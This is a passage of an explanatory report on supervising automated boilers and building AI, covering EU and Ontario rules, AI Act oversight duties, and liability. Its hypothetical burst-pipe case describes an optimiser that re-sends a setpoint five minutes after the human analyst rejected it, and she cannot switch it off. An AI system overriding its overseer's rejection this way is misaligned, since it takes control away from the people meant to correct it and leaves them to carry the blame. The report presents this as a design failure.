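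| Safe automatic shutdown after any malfunction | On site, at most 5 minutes away | The operator |
| Automatic shutdown, with alarms on site | Visits at least daily | A trained person on site |
| Advanced controls, with remote monitoring | Visits at least daily | A trained person at the remote centre |
| Continuous self-monitoring, including water chemistry | Visits at least every 72 hours | A trained person at the remote centre |

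The last level is extremely rare. The monitoring equipment is expensive, and risk assessments often reveal unforeseen problems. An owner also has to consider whether an operator could reach the boiler in bad weather. At this level, the boiler has to shut itself down if the remote connection fails.

At every level, a competent operator must be present when someone starts the boiler from cold or resets it after a safety shutdown. Staff who only monitor alarms are not allowed to reset it. Ontario has a similar rule, though in some small plants the chief engineer can let another person try one restart. These rules keep a person involved when a mistake could put a dangerous boiler back into service.

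In *Is your boiler house safe*, the inspection engineer Moore Holmes concludes that supervision "cannot be dispensed with completely". Moore Holmes worked for a company that sells inspections, but the guidance supports the conclusion, since even the most automated boiler it covers gets a visit every three days.

Attendance rules cover only part of a building's plant. Ontario's regulation excludes boilers that hold water below 100 °C, and New York's boiler rule covers only high-pressure boilers. An office heated by water at 70 °C may not need a licensed person for its boilers, although in New York it might still need one for its chillers. Because the rules exist to prevent explosions and leaks, they are poor evidence about whether a building needs an operator to save energy or keep people comfortable.

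### Automation as a legal requirement in the EU

The European Union's energy rules require automation and then reduce inspection. The 2024 version of the Energy Performance of Buildings Directive required non-residential buildings with heating or cooling systems above 290 kW to have automation and control systems by the end of 2024. The threshold falls to 70 kW at the end of 2029. Both requirements apply only where automation is technically and economically feasible. The system must record and analyse energy use, detect losses in efficiency and inform the person responsible for the building's technical management.

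Heating, ventilation and air-conditioning systems above 70 kW normally need an energy inspection at least every five years, or every three years if their boilers or chillers exceed 290 kW. Buildings with the required automation are exempt from these inspections, but not from the safety examinations that other laws require for boilers and pressure equipment.

The exemption makes some sense, because a valve that starts leaking a month after an inspection could waste energy for nearly five years before the next one, while software might find it within a day. But the software only reports the leak, and the directive sets no qualification for the person who receives the report, although inspectors must be qualified or certified. The exemption can therefore remove the only scheduled energy check by someone with proven competence. An owner could comply by installing an excellent monitoring system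 even if nobody reads its reports, and the Danish interviews described earlier suggest that this would not be unusual.

### When building AI counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act sets competence rules for people who oversee AI, but only for high-risk systems. Zech and colleagues write that the Act classifies building AI as low-risk. That is probably right for an optimiser that chooses start times in an office, but too broad to cover everything in a plant room. Software can become high-risk in two ways.

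One applies to products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts, pressure equipment and gas appliances. AI that serves as a safety component of such a product is high-risk if an outside body must assess the product's safety. An AI system that shuts down a boiler when its water runs low might qualify, but one that only chooses the water temperature to save gas probably would not.

The other concerns critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Act covers safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI that protects a district heating network from excessive pressure could qualify. Some data-centre systems could too, since the Act's introductory text includes fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres as an example. That text describes safety components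 as systems that protect people or infrastructure but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. An optimiser that runs everyday cooling doesn't fit that description well, but software that detects dangerous overheating and starts emergency cooling might.

It is less clear whether a hospital that heats only its own wards is engaged in "the supply of heating". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) interpret the Act but aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such a question. According to Cuatrecasas, another law firm, the draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, whether or not people are involved, so owners can't avoid the high-risk classification by having an operator approve each action. An owner who turns an energy optimiser into a safety system could take on the legal duties of its maker.

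For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A "reject" button that works for only five minutes would be hard to defend under this rule. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, though research suggests that awareness alone won't prevent it.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how these people keep their competence when AI does the routine work, or how anyone verifies it. A hospital could train an engineer in 2028 and still list that engineer as an overseer in 2033, even if the engineer had not diagnosed a fault unaided since the training.

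These duties do not yet apply, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, the National Law Review reports. The duties for critical infrastructure moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products. Systems already in use by those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, so an owner who starts using one before then may never have to comply.

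### One burst pipe and five parties

Most building AI will remain outside the high-risk rules, so contracts and ordinary liability law will usually determine who pays when it fails. For example, a contractor might replace a thermometer on the top floor of an office and connect it under the wrong name. The optimiser would then read the temperature of a warm storeroom instead of the cold top floor and turn down the heating over a freezing weekend.

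Dana, an analyst at a remote centre, notices a low reading from another thermometer and rejects the new setpoint. Five minutes later the optimiser sends it again. She has no permission to switch the software off, and neither the vendor nor the facility manager answers her calls. A pipe freezes and bursts, causing $400,000 of damage to a tenant's equipment.

| Party | Contribution to the failure | What would have helped |
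|---|---|---|
| Owner | Refused to pay for a separate frost thermostat | Buying one |
| Facility manager | Set no minimum temperature and gave the night staff no authority | A limit of 12 °C and a written right to switch the optimiser off |
| Contractor | Connected the thermometer wrongly | Warming it by hand and watching the screen |
| AI vendor | Let the software repeat a rejected command, with nobody on call | An override that lasts until somebody releases it |
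| Analyst | Rejected the setpoint but could not make that last | Authority, or someone to call |

The tenant would probably claim against the owner first, under the lease or for negligence, and the owner could then try to recover the money from the others. The contractor made the plainest mistake. The vendor may be harder to pursue, because software contracts often limit what the vendor has to pay. If the limit is one year's fees and the software costs $25,000 a year, the vendor would pay at most

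$25,000 ÷ $400,000 = 6.25%

of the damage. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software sold after 9 December 2026, make manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. They would help a person whom the failure injured, but not this tenant, because they exclude property used only for business.

Zech and colleagues write that facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort, but the responsibility often lies with someone above them. According to the Combustion Engineering Association, a British employer that owns or controls a steam boiler can hire contractors to help it comply but can't pass its legal responsibility to them or to an employee. In Ontario, the chief engineer is responsible for running the plant safely at all times, and the owner must provide the means to do so. If the owner had refused a necessary repair, the chief engineer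 could point to the owner's duty, preferably with a dated letter.

Dana could still get much of the blame. The log shows that she saw the low reading, and her job description probably says that she oversees the building. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a system they had little control over.

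The best-known prosecution of a person overseeing AI is less clear-cut. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers inadequately. Vasquez had a real chance to act, although Uber had given her a task that people do badly.

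Dana had no such chance. Negligence law generally asks whether someone took reasonable care in the circumstances, so a court should find little fault with an analyst who rejected the setting and called everyone she could. But her employer can dismiss her without going to court, and an internal report can attribute the flood to "human error" if it records only that she saw the warning. Her best protection is a record that also includes the repeated commands, the unanswered calls and the limits on her authority. It would be much fairer to blame her if the facility manager had authorised her to switch off the optimiser and she had ignored the warning.
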